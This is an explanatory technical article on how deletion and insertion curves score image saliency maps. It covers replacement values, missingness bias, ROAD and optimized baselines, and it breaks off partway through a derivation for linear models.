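# Design choices in deletion and insertion curves for saliency evaluation

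## How a deletion or insertion curve scores a saliency map

A saliency map gives each pixel or patch of an image a score that indicates how much it mattered to a neural network's prediction. Deletion and insertion curves are a widely used automatic test of these maps. The tester follows the map's ranking of the pixels, removing them for a deletion curve or restoring them for an insertion curve, and records the network's output after every edit. If the map gives its highest scores to the pixels the network relied on, the output should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion. Researchers summarize each curve by the area under it (AUC) and use that number to rank the methods that produce the maps.

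The networks are mostly image classifiers. A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. A saliency map is made for one class at a time. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that found a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, so the network apparently mistook that sheep for a cow, possibly because its training data had few black sheep.

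### Attribution methods

An attribution method assigns each pixel its score. Several start from the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes when a pixel changes slightly. Plain gradient saliency uses that rate as the pixel's score. Gradient times input multiplies it by the pixel's value, which in a linear model gives exactly the pixel's contribution. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral reference image to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference in the pixel's value between the two images. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image, because the raw gradient of a deep network can change sharply between nearly identical images. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which are coarse grids of detected features. It weights these maps by their gradients and stretches the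 result to the size of the image. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) defines all five in a benchmark of 14 methods.

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) passes the class score back through the network layer by layer, without using gradients. It splits each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so that the pixel scores add up exactly or nearly to the class score.

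Other methods need only the network's inputs and outputs. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and scores it by the drop in output. Shapley values, from game theory, score a patch by its average effect on the output over all combinations of the other patches. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, therefore treat Shapley values as a broader form of occlusion. Practical versions such as KernelSHAP sample some of those combinations. RISE, from Petsiuk and colleagues, runs the network on thousands of randomly masked copies of the picture and scores a pixel by the average class probability over the copies that left it visible.

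### Why a map needs a score

These methods give different maps for the same prediction, and as Gevaert and colleagues point out, nobody has a set of perfect scores to check them against. A tester therefore can't check a saliency map the way they would check a classifier's prediction, by comparing it with the correct label.

Researchers have often compared saliency maps with boxes or outlines that annotators drew around the object, but this comparison is unreliable whenever the network uses something other than the object. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car on a road. If the network relies on the road to recognise the car, a correct map will highlight the road and score worse when compared with a box around the car.

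Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, tested their maps on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their maps for a "3" gave high scores to blank pixels on the left of the digit, where an "8" would have strokes. When they inverted the highest-scoring blank pixels in images of 3s and 4s, the network's output for the true class fell fast. Inverting the top pixels of a "3" turned it into an "8". The blank areas did matter to the network, so scoring the maps against the outline of the digit would have wrongly penalized them for highlighting those areas.

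Deletion and insertion curves are meant to measure faithfulness, or how well a map reflects what the model actually used. Faithfulness can be defined formally in several ways, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that three established definitions can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the three, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, are closely related to the curves. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output drops when the top-ranked features are removed, and sufficiency measures how far it drops when only those features are kept. For a ranked map, comprehensiveness can be read from a single point on a deletion curve, and sufficiency from a single point on an insertion curve. A deletion score is therefore one way to measure faithfulness, and even the measure closest to it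 may rank maps differently.

### The two procedures

For a deletion curve the tester needs a network, an image, a saliency map for one class, and a number N of pixels to remove per step. The algorithm of Petsiuk and colleagues then runs as follows:

1. Run the network on the intact image and record the probability of the class. Call it h₀.
2. Sort the pixels by their scores in the map, highest first.
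3. Overwrite the next N pixels with the replacement value, which stands for "nothing here".
4. Run the network on the edited image and record the probability of the same class: h₁ after the first round, h₂ after the second, and so on.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no original pixel remains. Call the number of rounds n.
6. Plot each hᵢ against i/n, the fraction of the pixels gone, and compute the area under the curve.

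The insertion algorithm starts at the other end:

1. Take a version of the image in which replacement values cover everything (Petsiuk and colleagues use a blurred copy) and record the probability of the class as h₀.
2. Restore the N highest-scoring pixels from the original and record the probability again.
3. Repeat with the next N pixels until the original image is complete, then compute the area as before.

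A low area is good for deletion and a high one for insertion. The usual way to compute it is the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring readings with straight lines:

AUC = (1/n) × [ (h₀ + h₁)/2 + (h₁ + h₂)/2 + … + (hₙ₋₁ + hₙ)/2 ]

Dividing by n makes the horizontal axis run from 0 to 1, so the area under the curve equals its average height. If the curve plots probabilities, the area must also lie between 0 and 1.

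The tester computes the map once, on the intact image, and neither updates it nor retrains the network as pixels are deleted. The network was trained on whole images, so its output on a half-deleted one may fall simply because that image is unlike the training images, a problem called distribution shift.

A curve with n steps takes n + 1 runs of the network. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, removed one pixel at a time from images of 224 by 224 pixels, so they needed 50,177 runs to score one map for one image. A curve with a hundred steps needs only 101.

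### A worked example

Suppose a picture is cut into four patches, A, B, C and D, and a saliency map ranks them in that order, from most to least important. The network gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 on the intact picture, 0.40 without A, 0.20 without A and B, 0.10 without A, B and C, and 0.05 with all four patches removed. The four trapezoids under this deletion curve have average heights of 0.65, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.075, and each is a quarter wide. The deletion score is their total area, 1.175/4, or about 0.294.

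Suppose a second map swaps the top two patches and puts B first. Its curve differs only in the reading after the first deletion, because A and B are both missing from the second deletion onwards under either map. If the network still gives 0.70 without B, the area is about 0.369. The first map scores better by 0.075, which is the difference between 0.70 and 0.40 divided by four.

These readings don't determine the insertion score, because the first insertion step restores only A, producing an image that the deletion curve never includes. If the network outputs 0.05 for the fully replaced picture, 0.55 with A restored, 0.75 with A and B, 0.85 with A, B and C, and 0.90 for the whole picture, the insertion area is about 0.656.

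Replacing different combinations of four patches gives sixteen possible pictures, and a curve that changes one patch at a time includes five of them. Every curve includes the intact and the fully replaced picture, so only the other three scores can differ between saliency maps. With a hundred patches, the curve includes a far smaller share, 101 of 2¹⁰⁰ possible pictures.

### Only the ranking counts

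Both algorithms use the scores only to sort the pixels. Suppose one map gives the four patches 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, and another gives them 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22. Patch A is by far the most important on the first map, while all four are about equally important on the second. Because the order is the same, both maps produce the same five pictures and the same score of 0.294, which some critics consider a flaw in the test. Any change to a map that keeps the order, such as squaring positive scores or rescaling them for display, also leaves the result unchanged.

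In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) define a heatmap (their word for a saliency map), for the purpose of evaluation, as a sequence of locations ordered from most to least relevant.

Anything that changes the order of the pixels changes the score, including steps that look routine. Many methods give negative scores to pixels that count as evidence against the class. Sorting by signed score puts those pixels last, but if the tester takes absolute values first, a pixel at −0.8 moves ahead of one at 0.5. DEEL, the research group behind the Xplique software library, warns users in its documentation not to take absolute values before computing these metrics. Many methods also score the red, green and blue values separately, so the tester has to merge three numbers into one, and the way they are merged can change the order.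 LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on partly hidden images, produces ties because it gives every pixel in a segment the same score. The order within a segment then depends only on the sorting routine.

### From pixel flipping to RISE

Bach and colleagues introduced pixel flipping, the oldest of the three founding protocols, in the same paper as LRP. They flipped pixels in MNIST digits by multiplying their values by −1, which works because nearly every pixel is close to fully white (−1) or fully black (1). In their illustrated examples, they flipped 1% of the pixels at a time, highest score first, until the network changed its predicted label. They also plotted the mean prediction over the 983 fours and 1,011 threes in the test set. Flipping high-scoring pixels reduced the output for the true class sharply, while flipping pixels with scores near zero reduced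 it slowly. Pixels in photographs have no such natural opposite, and Bach and colleagues noted that a gray box may hide a flower well but will not hide a gray road or the fur of a koala.

Later in 2015, Samek and colleagues applied the procedure to photographs and called it region perturbation. They replaced regions of 9 by 9 pixels with random values from a uniform distribution. They reasoned that a region counts as highly relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the output, so the test should not depend on one specialised way of removing information. They perturbed only the first 100 regions, 15.7% of the image, because they cared only about the order of the highly relevant regions. They used 5,040 images from each of three datasets and repeated each run ten times to reduce the effect of randomness.

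They named removal from the top of the ranking "most relevant first" (MoRF), and they summarised the curve by the area over it, the AOPC. With L perturbation steps, the AOPC for one image is

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) × [ (h₀ − h₀) + (h₀ − h₁) + … + (h₀ − h_L) ]

and the reported figure is its average over all images. High is good. The four-patch example has an AOPC of 0.57, against a trapezoid area of 0.294, and the two figures look as if they came from different tests. They are nearly the same measurement. The AOPC equals h₀ minus the plain average of the readings, and h₀ does not depend on the map. The trapezoid area differs from the plain average only in how it weights the first and last readings, which are also the same for every map if deletion runs to the end with a fixed replacement value. On a complete curve, then, the two formulas always rank maps identically. On a curve that stops at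 15.7% the last reading does depend on the map, and a close contest could go either way.

LRP scored better than plain gradient saliency and deconvolution (an older method that projects activations back to the image) on all three datasets. With the same classifier, the gradient maps did worse than a random order on one dataset and, at least at first, clearly better than random on another. Samek and colleagues suspected that the images in the first of these datasets differed too much from the classifier's training images.

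Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the names "deletion" and "insertion" for the test in 2018. They ran both curves on ImageNet photographs until every pixel had been removed or restored, and recorded the probability of the top class. For insertion, they started from a blurred copy of the image, because pixels restored to a plain background leave sharp edges, and an oval region on a blank canvas may look to the classifier like a balloon. Blur reduces this problem, and it also gave higher insertion scores for every method. For deletion, they set pixels to a constant instead of blurring them, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

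On ResNet50, RISE had the best deletion score of the four methods at 0.108, followed by LIME (0.122), Grad-CAM (0.123) and sliding-window occlusion (0.142). It also had the best insertion score at 0.727, followed by LIME (0.694), Grad-CAM (0.677) and occlusion (0.662). The methods ranked in the same order on both tests with a second network, VGG16. This agreement is reassuring, but it comes from one dataset and one pair of replacement values.

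These are averages, and results on single images can contradict them. Brunke and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with RISE by deletion, using the same replacement value as Petsiuk and colleagues. Grad-CAM scored better on a picture of a chimpanzee, and RISE on a picture of a beacon.

Each of the three founding papers used the test on a method that some of its own authors had devised, and that method came first in both comparisons with rivals. Samek and colleagues deny that the setup helped LRP. They argue that the test assumes only that a good map ranks pixels by relevance, and that it does not use LRP's rule for distributing the class score. This answers the charge of circularity in principle, but it does not show whether LRP would still have come first with a different replacement value or region size.

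### What "zero" means in RISE

In Petsiuk and colleagues' deletion algorithm, the tester sets the next N pixels to 0, which would mean black in an ordinary image file. In their main text, however, they refer to a constant gray level.

Preprocessing explains why a pixel set to zero can be gray instead of black. Before an image enters the network, software usually subtracts the average pixel value of the training data, μ, and often divides by the standard deviation, σ, so a raw value a becomes (a − μ)/σ. This is zero when a equals μ, so a pixel set to zero after this step has the dataset's average colour, a dull gray. A black pixel becomes −μ/σ. Brunke and colleagues identify the RISE replacement as zero after preprocessing, which fits the remark about gray. For insertion, they give the blur a standard deviation of 5 pixels.

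RISE replaces deleted pixels with the dataset mean, not black. The difference is easy to miss because two testers can follow the same written instruction, one before preprocessing and the other after it, and run different tests under the same name.

### What a tester has to fix

Attribench, a Python library for benchmarking saliency maps, requires users to choose the replacement values and the form of the output. By default, it takes the most relevant features first and goes from none of the features to all of them in 100 steps. In any software, a deletion or insertion score depends on the following settings.

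- The replacement value, separately for deletion and insertion, and whether it goes in before or after preprocessing. If it is random, the number of repeats belongs here too.
- The patch, meaning the smallest group of pixels that goes at once, and the rule that turns pixel scores into a patch score. Gevaert and colleagues take the average.
- The step, or how many pixels or patches change between two readings.
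- The point at which the curve stops. Petsiuk and colleagues go to 100%, while Gevaert and colleagues remove at most 15% of the pixels.
- Which end of the ranking goes first.
- How to treat negative scores, colour channels and ties before sorting.
- The class that the curve follows and the form of its output. Probability and logit are the common choices, but the metric catalogue of DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, also lists normalised differences, losses and accuracy.
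- The formula for the area, including any normalisation.
- The images that enter the average. Gevaert and colleagues used 256 per dataset, all of which the network had classified correctly; Samek and colleagues used 5,040 and explained whatever label the network predicted, right or wrong.

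## Replacement values and what the model sees after deletion

Deleting a word from a sentence leaves a shorter sentence, but most image classifiers can't process an image with missing pixels. A convolutional network slides small filters across a full grid of numbers, and Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that this grid can't have gaps. Testers therefore delete a pixel by overwriting it, so the output depends on the replacement value as well as on the loss of the original.

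Every replacement value fits one formula. Let I be the original image, M a mask that equals 1 at deleted pixels and 0 everywhere else, and R a second image that supplies the replacements. The edited image is

I′ = I × (1 − M) + R × M

where the multiplication goes pixel by pixel. Papers also call R the baseline, reference or imputer. Much depends on whether the tester computes R from I. If not, R can't bring back any of the deleted content, but it will usually clash with the pixels around it. If so, it blends in better and may restore part of what the tester wanted gone.

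### Flat colours

The simplest choice is black, which sets R to 0 everywhere before preprocessing. None of the deleted content survives, but the network receives a hard-edged black shape in its place. Black also isn't neutral. A black patch on a black cat removes very little, just as a gray box can't hide a gray road.

The dataset mean is the average colour of the training images, usually a dull gray. It removes as much as black does and contrasts less with a typical photograph, but the patch is still flat and has sharp edges. Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues (2024), who work with microscope images of tissue, describe it in *IBO* as a middle ground between black and blur.

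As the RISE protocol showed, "zero" is black before the usual normalization and the mean colour after it. Some preprocessing instead rescales pixels to the range −1 to 1, which makes zero mid-grey whatever the dataset. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) lists "zero" and the dataset mean as separate entries among its eleven replacement values, although the two would coincide if zero were inserted after subtracting the mean.

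The local mean is the average colour of the image under test. This one colour can reveal a little about the original, since a deep blue patch is more likely in a picture of the sea than of a kitchen. The patch looks as flat as one filled with the dataset mean, but its colour is less out of place.

Testers can also draw replacement colours from the image. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, draw one colour and fill the whole patch with it. Afshar and colleagues draw a new colour for every pixel, which produces speckle. Both methods are called "histogram", and both preserve the image's palette but not the arrangement of the deleted pixels.

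### Noise and blur

With noise replacement, the tester draws each value at random, for instance from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, or uniformly between 0 and 1. This removes all of the deleted content but adds fine-grained static that photographs almost never contain. The score also changes a little from one draw to the next.

Picard and colleagues use noise in two ways. Their list of replacement values describes replacing a pixel with noise, but their proof about linear models adds a uniform draw between 0 and 1 to the pixel's original value. This brightens the pixel by 0.5 on average and leaves much of the original in place. The distinction matters because the proof shows that adding noise favours different attribution methods from setting pixels to zero.

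Blur replaces each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood in the original image. How much detail survives depends on the width of the blur. A narrow blur removes the texture of a dog's fur but leaves the dog recognisable, while a very wide one leaves little more than broad areas of colour. Jain and colleagues used a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 pixels and could still roughly tell by eye what a completely blurred photograph showed. They also cut the Gaussian off at a window of 21 pixels, or one standard deviation on each side, so the actual blur was narrower than the standard deviation suggests. Testers therefore need to report both the standard deviation and the window size. Blurring part of a sharp picture creates only a mild artefact, an out-of-focus spot, because the blur leaves some of the original content in place.

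Picard and colleagues also shuffle pixels, either across the whole image or within a small area. Shuffling keeps every colour but destroys the arrangement, although the local version keeps the coarse layout, much as a blur does, and adds pixel-level noise.

### Borrowed and reconstructed pixels

Blücher and colleagues take replacement patches from a randomly chosen training image. This removes all the original content from the replaced regions, and each new patch, taken alone, is part of a real photograph. But the network then has to classify a collage, and if the donor image shows a duck, the new patches are evidence for "duck". Averaging the output over many donors would help, but each additional donor requires more computation.

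Classical inpainting fills the hole using the pixels around it. The usual choice is Alexandru Telea's algorithm, which is included in the OpenCV library and which papers often call "cv2". It extends the colours at the edge of the hole inward, so a patch deleted from a clear sky comes back nearly as it was, while a larger hole across a detailed object fills with smears. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) uses this method to limit uncontrolled behaviour of the classifier on images unlike its training data. Samek and colleagues used a simple inpainting algorithm in their 2020 review for a similar reason, to avoid visual artefacts.

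Noisy linear imputation, by Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, also uses the surroundings, with one equation for each deleted pixel:

x = (1/6) × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + (1/12) × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

The tester sets each deleted pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with direct neighbours getting twice the weight of diagonal ones. This gives one equation per deleted pixel, in which intact neighbours are known values and missing ones are unknowns. The equations for a whole hole form one linear system, which a computer can solve quickly even when it is large, because each equation involves at most nine pixels. The tester then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that a network can't learn to recognise pixels that are exact averages of their neighbours.

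Suppose two adjacent pixels a and b are missing on either side of a vertical edge, where everything on a's side is dark (0.2) and everything on b's side is bright (0.8). The equations are

a = 0.267 + b/6
b = 0.567 + a/6

and the solution is about 0.37 for a and 0.63 for b, before the noise. The edge is still there, in the right place, but it has softened. In larger holes the softening adds up, and Afshar and colleagues find the filled regions noticeably blurrier than the rest of the picture.

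Generative models can fill holes with sharp detail. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a realistic image in many small steps. The RePaint procedure uses such a model to fill holes. At each step it puts back a suitably noisy copy of the intact pixels, so that the model completes the picture around them, and it repeats steps to make the two parts fit. The result often looks like an untouched photograph. The model can restore anything that the surroundings imply, and it may also invent things. Rong and colleagues tried an older kind of generative model, a generative adversarial network (GAN), and got a dog with new patterns on its body.

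### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in 10,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded the predictions of a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. With half of each picture removed at random, the predictions were concentrated in a few classes unrelated to the photographs, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The researchers call this missingness bias. Scattered black squares look something like a crossword, which may explain that prediction. The bias distorts deletion curves, since the probability of the correct class falls partly because of the squares themselves, not just the loss of what they cover.

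The bias changed predictions quickly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least salient patches first. By the time they had covered a quarter of the image, the new predictions were largely unrelated in meaning to the original ones. Replacing patches with the dataset's mean gray, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave much the same result as black. Blur reduced the bias without removing it, but it also leaves some of the original information in the image.

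They then ran what amounts to a deletion test, scoring each image's patches in four ways: with LIME maps for the ResNet-50 under test, a copy trained from a different random start, and a different kind of network, and with random numbers. Removing the top-ranked patches changed the ResNet-50's predictions at about the same rate in all four cases. For this network and replacement value, the test didn't distinguish the network's own LIME map from random numbers.

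Vision transformers can avoid this problem because they don't need a full grid. They cut the image into patches and turn each patch into a token, a list of numbers that records the patch's content and position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so the tester can drop the tokens of deleted patches without replacing them. With dropped tokens, Jain and colleagues found almost no missingness bias, and the four maps separated as they should. Deleting patches according to the transformer's own map changed its predictions fastest, followed by the map from its differently trained copy, while the ResNet's map and the random scores had little effect. The architecture accounts for part of the reduction in bias. When they blacked out pixels instead, the transformer still showed less bias than the ResNet, though more than with dropped tokens.

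How scattered the deleted pixels are can also affect the score. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) replaced pixels in ImageNet photographs with zeros or random noise and measured the score of a VGG-16 network. At the start of the curve, deleting pixels in random order lowered the score faster than following Grad-CAM's order. The random pixels are unlikely to hold more information than the ones Grad-CAM picks. Deleting scattered single pixels leaves nearly every part of the object visible but adds thousands of tiny sharp spots, which may be what lowers the score. The gradient-based maps that did best in the test also pick isolated pixels, whereas Grad-CAM picks a connected region.

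Wang and Wang roughly separated the effects of location and scatter. They deleted the 15,000 to 30,000 pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest, but in random order, which scattered the deletions within Grad-CAM's region. The score fell faster than under either Grad-CAM's own order or a fully random one, so both location and scatter mattered. The advantage over Grad-CAM's order was largest when about half of the chosen pixels had been deleted and vanished once all of them had, because both orders had then deleted the same set. With these replacement values, a deletion curve therefore favors speckled maps for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

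### Removal against distribution shift

A good replacement value should remove the information in the deleted pixels without making the image so strange that the strangeness alone changes the output. Picard and colleagues quantify each requirement.

To measure removal, they record the network's logits as the replacement covers more of the image, averaged over the dataset. They treat a larger fall in the logits as more information removed. To measure distribution shift, they take the distance from the edited image to the nearest training image in the network's feature space, which is made up of the lists of numbers that its internal layers compute. A large distance means that the training set contained nothing similar. They use feature distance rather than pixel distance because an image can look odd to a person and still produce typical features in the network, or the reverse.

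Picard and colleagues tested existing replacement values on a ResNet-50 and found none that both lowered the logits well and kept the images close to the training data. The values that lowered the logits most also moved the images furthest from that data. This shift affects insertion curves more than deletion curves, because an insertion curve starts from a fully replaced image. About 80% of the insertion area came from images far outside the training distribution, while most of the deletion area came from images still close to it.

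The trade-off between removing information and avoiding distribution shift is plausible, but the measurements somewhat exaggerate it. A logit can fall because information has been removed or because the image no longer resembles the training data, and the removal score includes both effects. A replacement value that removed no information but made the image unlike the training data could therefore score well on removal and badly on shift, which is the pattern Picard and colleagues report.

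They add a simpler check, which is to feed the network images made entirely of one replacement value. If that value really stands for "nothing here", every class should get about the same logit. For most of the replacement values, the network instead predicted some class with high confidence.

### The husky on the snow

Picard and colleagues argue against inpainting, although it produces realistic images and so seems a natural way to meet both demands. They use an example from the paper that introduced LIME, in which a classifier distinguishes huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A faithful map highlights the snow, so the snow is deleted first. The inpainting model then fills the gap with more snow to match the rest of the scene, and the probability hardly changes. A map that wrongly highlights the dog does remove the dog, but the model fills that gap with snow too, which adds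 to the evidence the classifier uses. The deletion curve therefore stays high for the faithful map, even though a high curve is supposed to indicate a bad map.

In a second example, one map deletes scattered pixels and another deletes a structured region. A diffusion model restores essentially the same picture from both, so the two maps get the same deletion score. A tester would conclude that the maps are equally good, but their scores match because the inpainting model undid both deletions.

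Afshar and colleagues partly solve this problem by training their diffusion model only on healthy tissue. When a map marks a tumour and the tester deletes it, the model can only fill the gap with healthy tissue. Their replacements scored nearly twice as well on a measure of perceptual similarity as the best existing alternative. They also report that the test's precision in predicting how well explanation methods perform rose from 42% to 71%. The approach works because "no tumour" is a well-defined state with plenty of examples. It would be hard to repeat for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and where nobody knows in advance which background a network relies on. In the husky example, the tester would need to know that the network relied on snow before training the inpainting model, but the map was supposed to reveal that.

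### An optimized replacement image

Picard and colleagues conclude that the replacement should depend on the network but not on the image under test. They use optimization to search for a picture that the network treats as empty.

The search uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, its strength, and a phase, which sets where its crests fall. They fix the magnitudes at the average over the dataset, so that the mixture of coarse and fine detail matches real photographs, and adjust only the phases:

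φ* = the φ that minimizes ‖ f( F⁻¹( r·e^(iφ) ) ) ‖²

Here r holds the fixed magnitudes, φ holds the phases, F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, and f is the network up to its penultimate layer. The search drives the features at that layer toward zero. The classifier's last layer multiplies these features by weights and adds a constant for each class, so when all the features are zero, it outputs only the constants.

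On the two measures, removal and shift, this image gave a better compromise than the existing replacement values. That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the method optimizes nearly the same quantities that the measures record. Zero features leave almost nothing in the logits, so the removal score is good by construction. The shift score also stays low, because the distance from zero features to the nearest training image is at most the length of the shortest feature vector in the training set. Both guarantees apply only to the complete replacement image, but nearly every point on a deletion curve comes from an image that is part photograph and part replacement, which the method does not optimize.

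Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search is not guaranteed to find the best replacement image. The images they produced for nine ImageNet networks differ widely, so anyone comparing maps across networks would have to use a different replacement for each. Seams also remain, because the replacement does not depend on the surrounding photograph. Picard and colleagues accept that any replacement independent of the photograph will run into some form of the trade-off, and they leave open whether better inpainting could one day avoid it.

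### Blücher's random-deletion experiment

Distribution shift is easier to study without a saliency map. Blücher and colleagues deleted patches in random order and recorded the probability of the class the network predicted for the intact image. The random-order area is the area under the resulting curve, averaged over random orders. Because no map is involved, this area depends only on how the patches are deleted. They treat a high value as a sign of reliable deletion, meaning that the network can still use the patches that remain.

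They then varied the settings one at a time, each between extremes. The replacement values ran from the dataset mean to a diffusion model, the patches from a few large ones to many small ones, and the shapes from plain squares to outlines drawn by a segmentation program. They summarise the variation in the random-order area as interquartile ranges:

| Setting | Variation in random-order area |
|---|---|
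| Replacement value | 0.188 |
| Number of patches | 0.074 |
| Model | 0.055 |
| Patch shape | 0.037 |

The replacement value mattered about two and a half times as much as the number of patches and five times as much as their shape. These figures depend on the range of options the experiment covered. A tester who chose only between black and gray would see less variation from the replacement value, and one who compared more kinds of network might see more variation from the choice of model.

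Blücher and colleagues compared two ResNet-50s with the same architecture but different training. One was the standard version, and the other came from the software library timm, whose training recipe alters the images much more heavily. When they covered patches with the dataset mean, the standard network soon stopped predicting the class, while the timm network kept predicting it confidently with most of the image hidden. They conclude that the timm network had learned during training to ignore flat patches. Whether the dataset mean is a good replacement value therefore depends on the model and can't be judged from the edited image alone.

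Diffusion inpainting gave the highest area under the random-order deletion curve on both networks. Patches from other training images made the curve fall steeply, because the network's input then mixed real content from two different scenes.

Picard and colleagues would read a high random-order area the other way, as a sign that the replacement has failed to remove information. Both groups measure nearly the same thing, the output for the original class on a partly replaced image, but Picard and colleagues want it to be low and the other group wants it to be high. Both views have some merit, because the output should stay high while informative patches remain and fall when they are gone. An average over random deletions can't separate the information that remains from the information that inpainting has restored.

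Dropped tokens help test whether inpainting restores deleted content, because dropping a token can't restore anything. Blücher and colleagues compared diffusion inpainting with dropped tokens on a vision transformer and found that the two curves ran close together. The network's internal features for the remaining patches were also similar. If the diffusion model had been restoring much useful content, its curve should have been clearly higher. This is the best evidence for using diffusion as a replacement, but it covers only random deletion. Following a map that removes all the snow and leaves the dog creates a different kind of hole, and the husky argument still applies there.

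### ROAD and the shape of the mask

Rong and colleagues found that information can also survive deletion in the outline of the deleted area, which may reveal the class even if a replacement value wipes out every deleted pixel. They imagine a task in which a network must decide whether an object is on the left or the right. A correct map marks the object, the tester deletes it, and the blank area shows where the object was. A network trained on such pictures could answer perfectly from the blank area alone, so the correct map would look like a failure.

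They express this in terms of mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. With C for the class, M for the mask and x′ for the edited image:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a classifier can be on the edited images. The test should measure only the first term on the right, which is the class information in the remaining pixel values once the mask is known. The second term is the class information in the mask itself. The last term subtracts the part of that information that can't be read off the edited image. When a flat colour replaces the deleted pixels, the mask can be read off the image, so the last term is zero and the left side includes all of the mask's class information.

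On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values. For one attribution method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images.

A network can exploit masks in this way only if it has been trained on them, and an ordinary deletion curve uses the original network, which has not. The visible mask instead lowers that network's accuracy through distribution shift, and Rong and colleagues' figures show how much. They deleted the same pixels with each replacement method, choosing the top 10% according to a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients. The original network's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 44% with the mean colour, 68% with noisy linear imputation and 75% with the GAN. At 50% deleted, the three figures were 15%, 46% and 67%.

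ROAD (Remove and Debias) aims to make the mask hard to detect by replacing deleted pixels using noisy linear imputation. It then evaluates the original network without retraining. A small detector trained to tell replaced pixels from original ones was almost never wrong when the replacement was the mean colour, but made far more mistakes with noisy linear imputation.

To show that ROAD improves the test, Rong and colleagues compared the usual deletion order, most relevant first (MoRF), with its reverse, least relevant first (LeRF), under which a good map should keep accuracy high. If both orders measure faithfulness, they should rank attribution methods alike. Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods on CIFAR-10 under each order and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation rose from 0.01 when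 they replaced deleted pixels with the mean colour to 0.58 when they used ROAD's noisy linear imputation. When they also retrained the network on the edited images, the same change in replacement raised it from −0.01 to 0.61.

The gain did not carry over to their second dataset, Food-101, which has larger photographs of dishes. Without retraining, as in ROAD, the correlation fell from 0.32 with the mean colour to −0.03 with noisy linear imputation. With retraining, it rose from −0.26 to 0.26. Rong and colleagues note that the curves on Food-101 often lie so close together that small differences reorder the methods. That may well explain the result, but a test whose rankings depend on such small differences isn't much use for choosing a method on that dataset, with either replacement value.

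Rong and colleagues' results with the GAN also cast doubt on whether hiding the mask produced the gain. The GAN's replacements were the hardest of the three for the detector to spot, so if the argument about leakage were right, they should have given the most consistent rankings. But with the GAN, the correlation between MoRF and LeRF on CIFAR-10 without retraining was −0.07. Rong and colleagues point to the artefacts that the GAN introduces when much of the image is missing. If they are right, a replacement can be hard to detect and still change what the network responds to.

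## Why a replacement value favours some attribution methods

The replacement value can determine which attribution method scores best even when distribution shift has no effect. The clearest case is a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Changing a pixel has the same effect on the output whether the rest of the image is intact or mostly deleted, so any advantage for one method must come from the replacement value.

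### The best removal order in a linear model

Write the model's output as f(x) = w·x + c. Here x lists the features (say, pixel values), w holds one weight per feature, and c is a constant. Replacing feature i with bᵢ changes the output by wᵢ(bᵢ − xᵢ), so the output drops by

gᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ)

The drop is the same whichever features have already gone. If gᵢ is negative, the output rises.

Now suppose the tester deletes all d features one at a time and adds up the readings, starting with the intact image. The first deletion lowers all d later readings, the next one lowers d − 1 of them, and the last lowers only the final reading. With g(1) for the drop from the feature deleted first, g(2) for the next, and so on:

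sum of readings = (d + 1) × f(x) − [ d × g(1) + (d − 1) × g(2) + … + 1 × g(d) ]

Only the bracket depends on the order, so the deletion score is lowest when the bracket is largest. By the rearrangement inequality, if we pair the numbers in two lists, multiply each pair and add the products, the total is largest when both lists are sorted in the same order. The largest multiplier here, d, belongs to the feature deleted first, so deleting features from the largest gᵢ to the smallest gives the lowest score.

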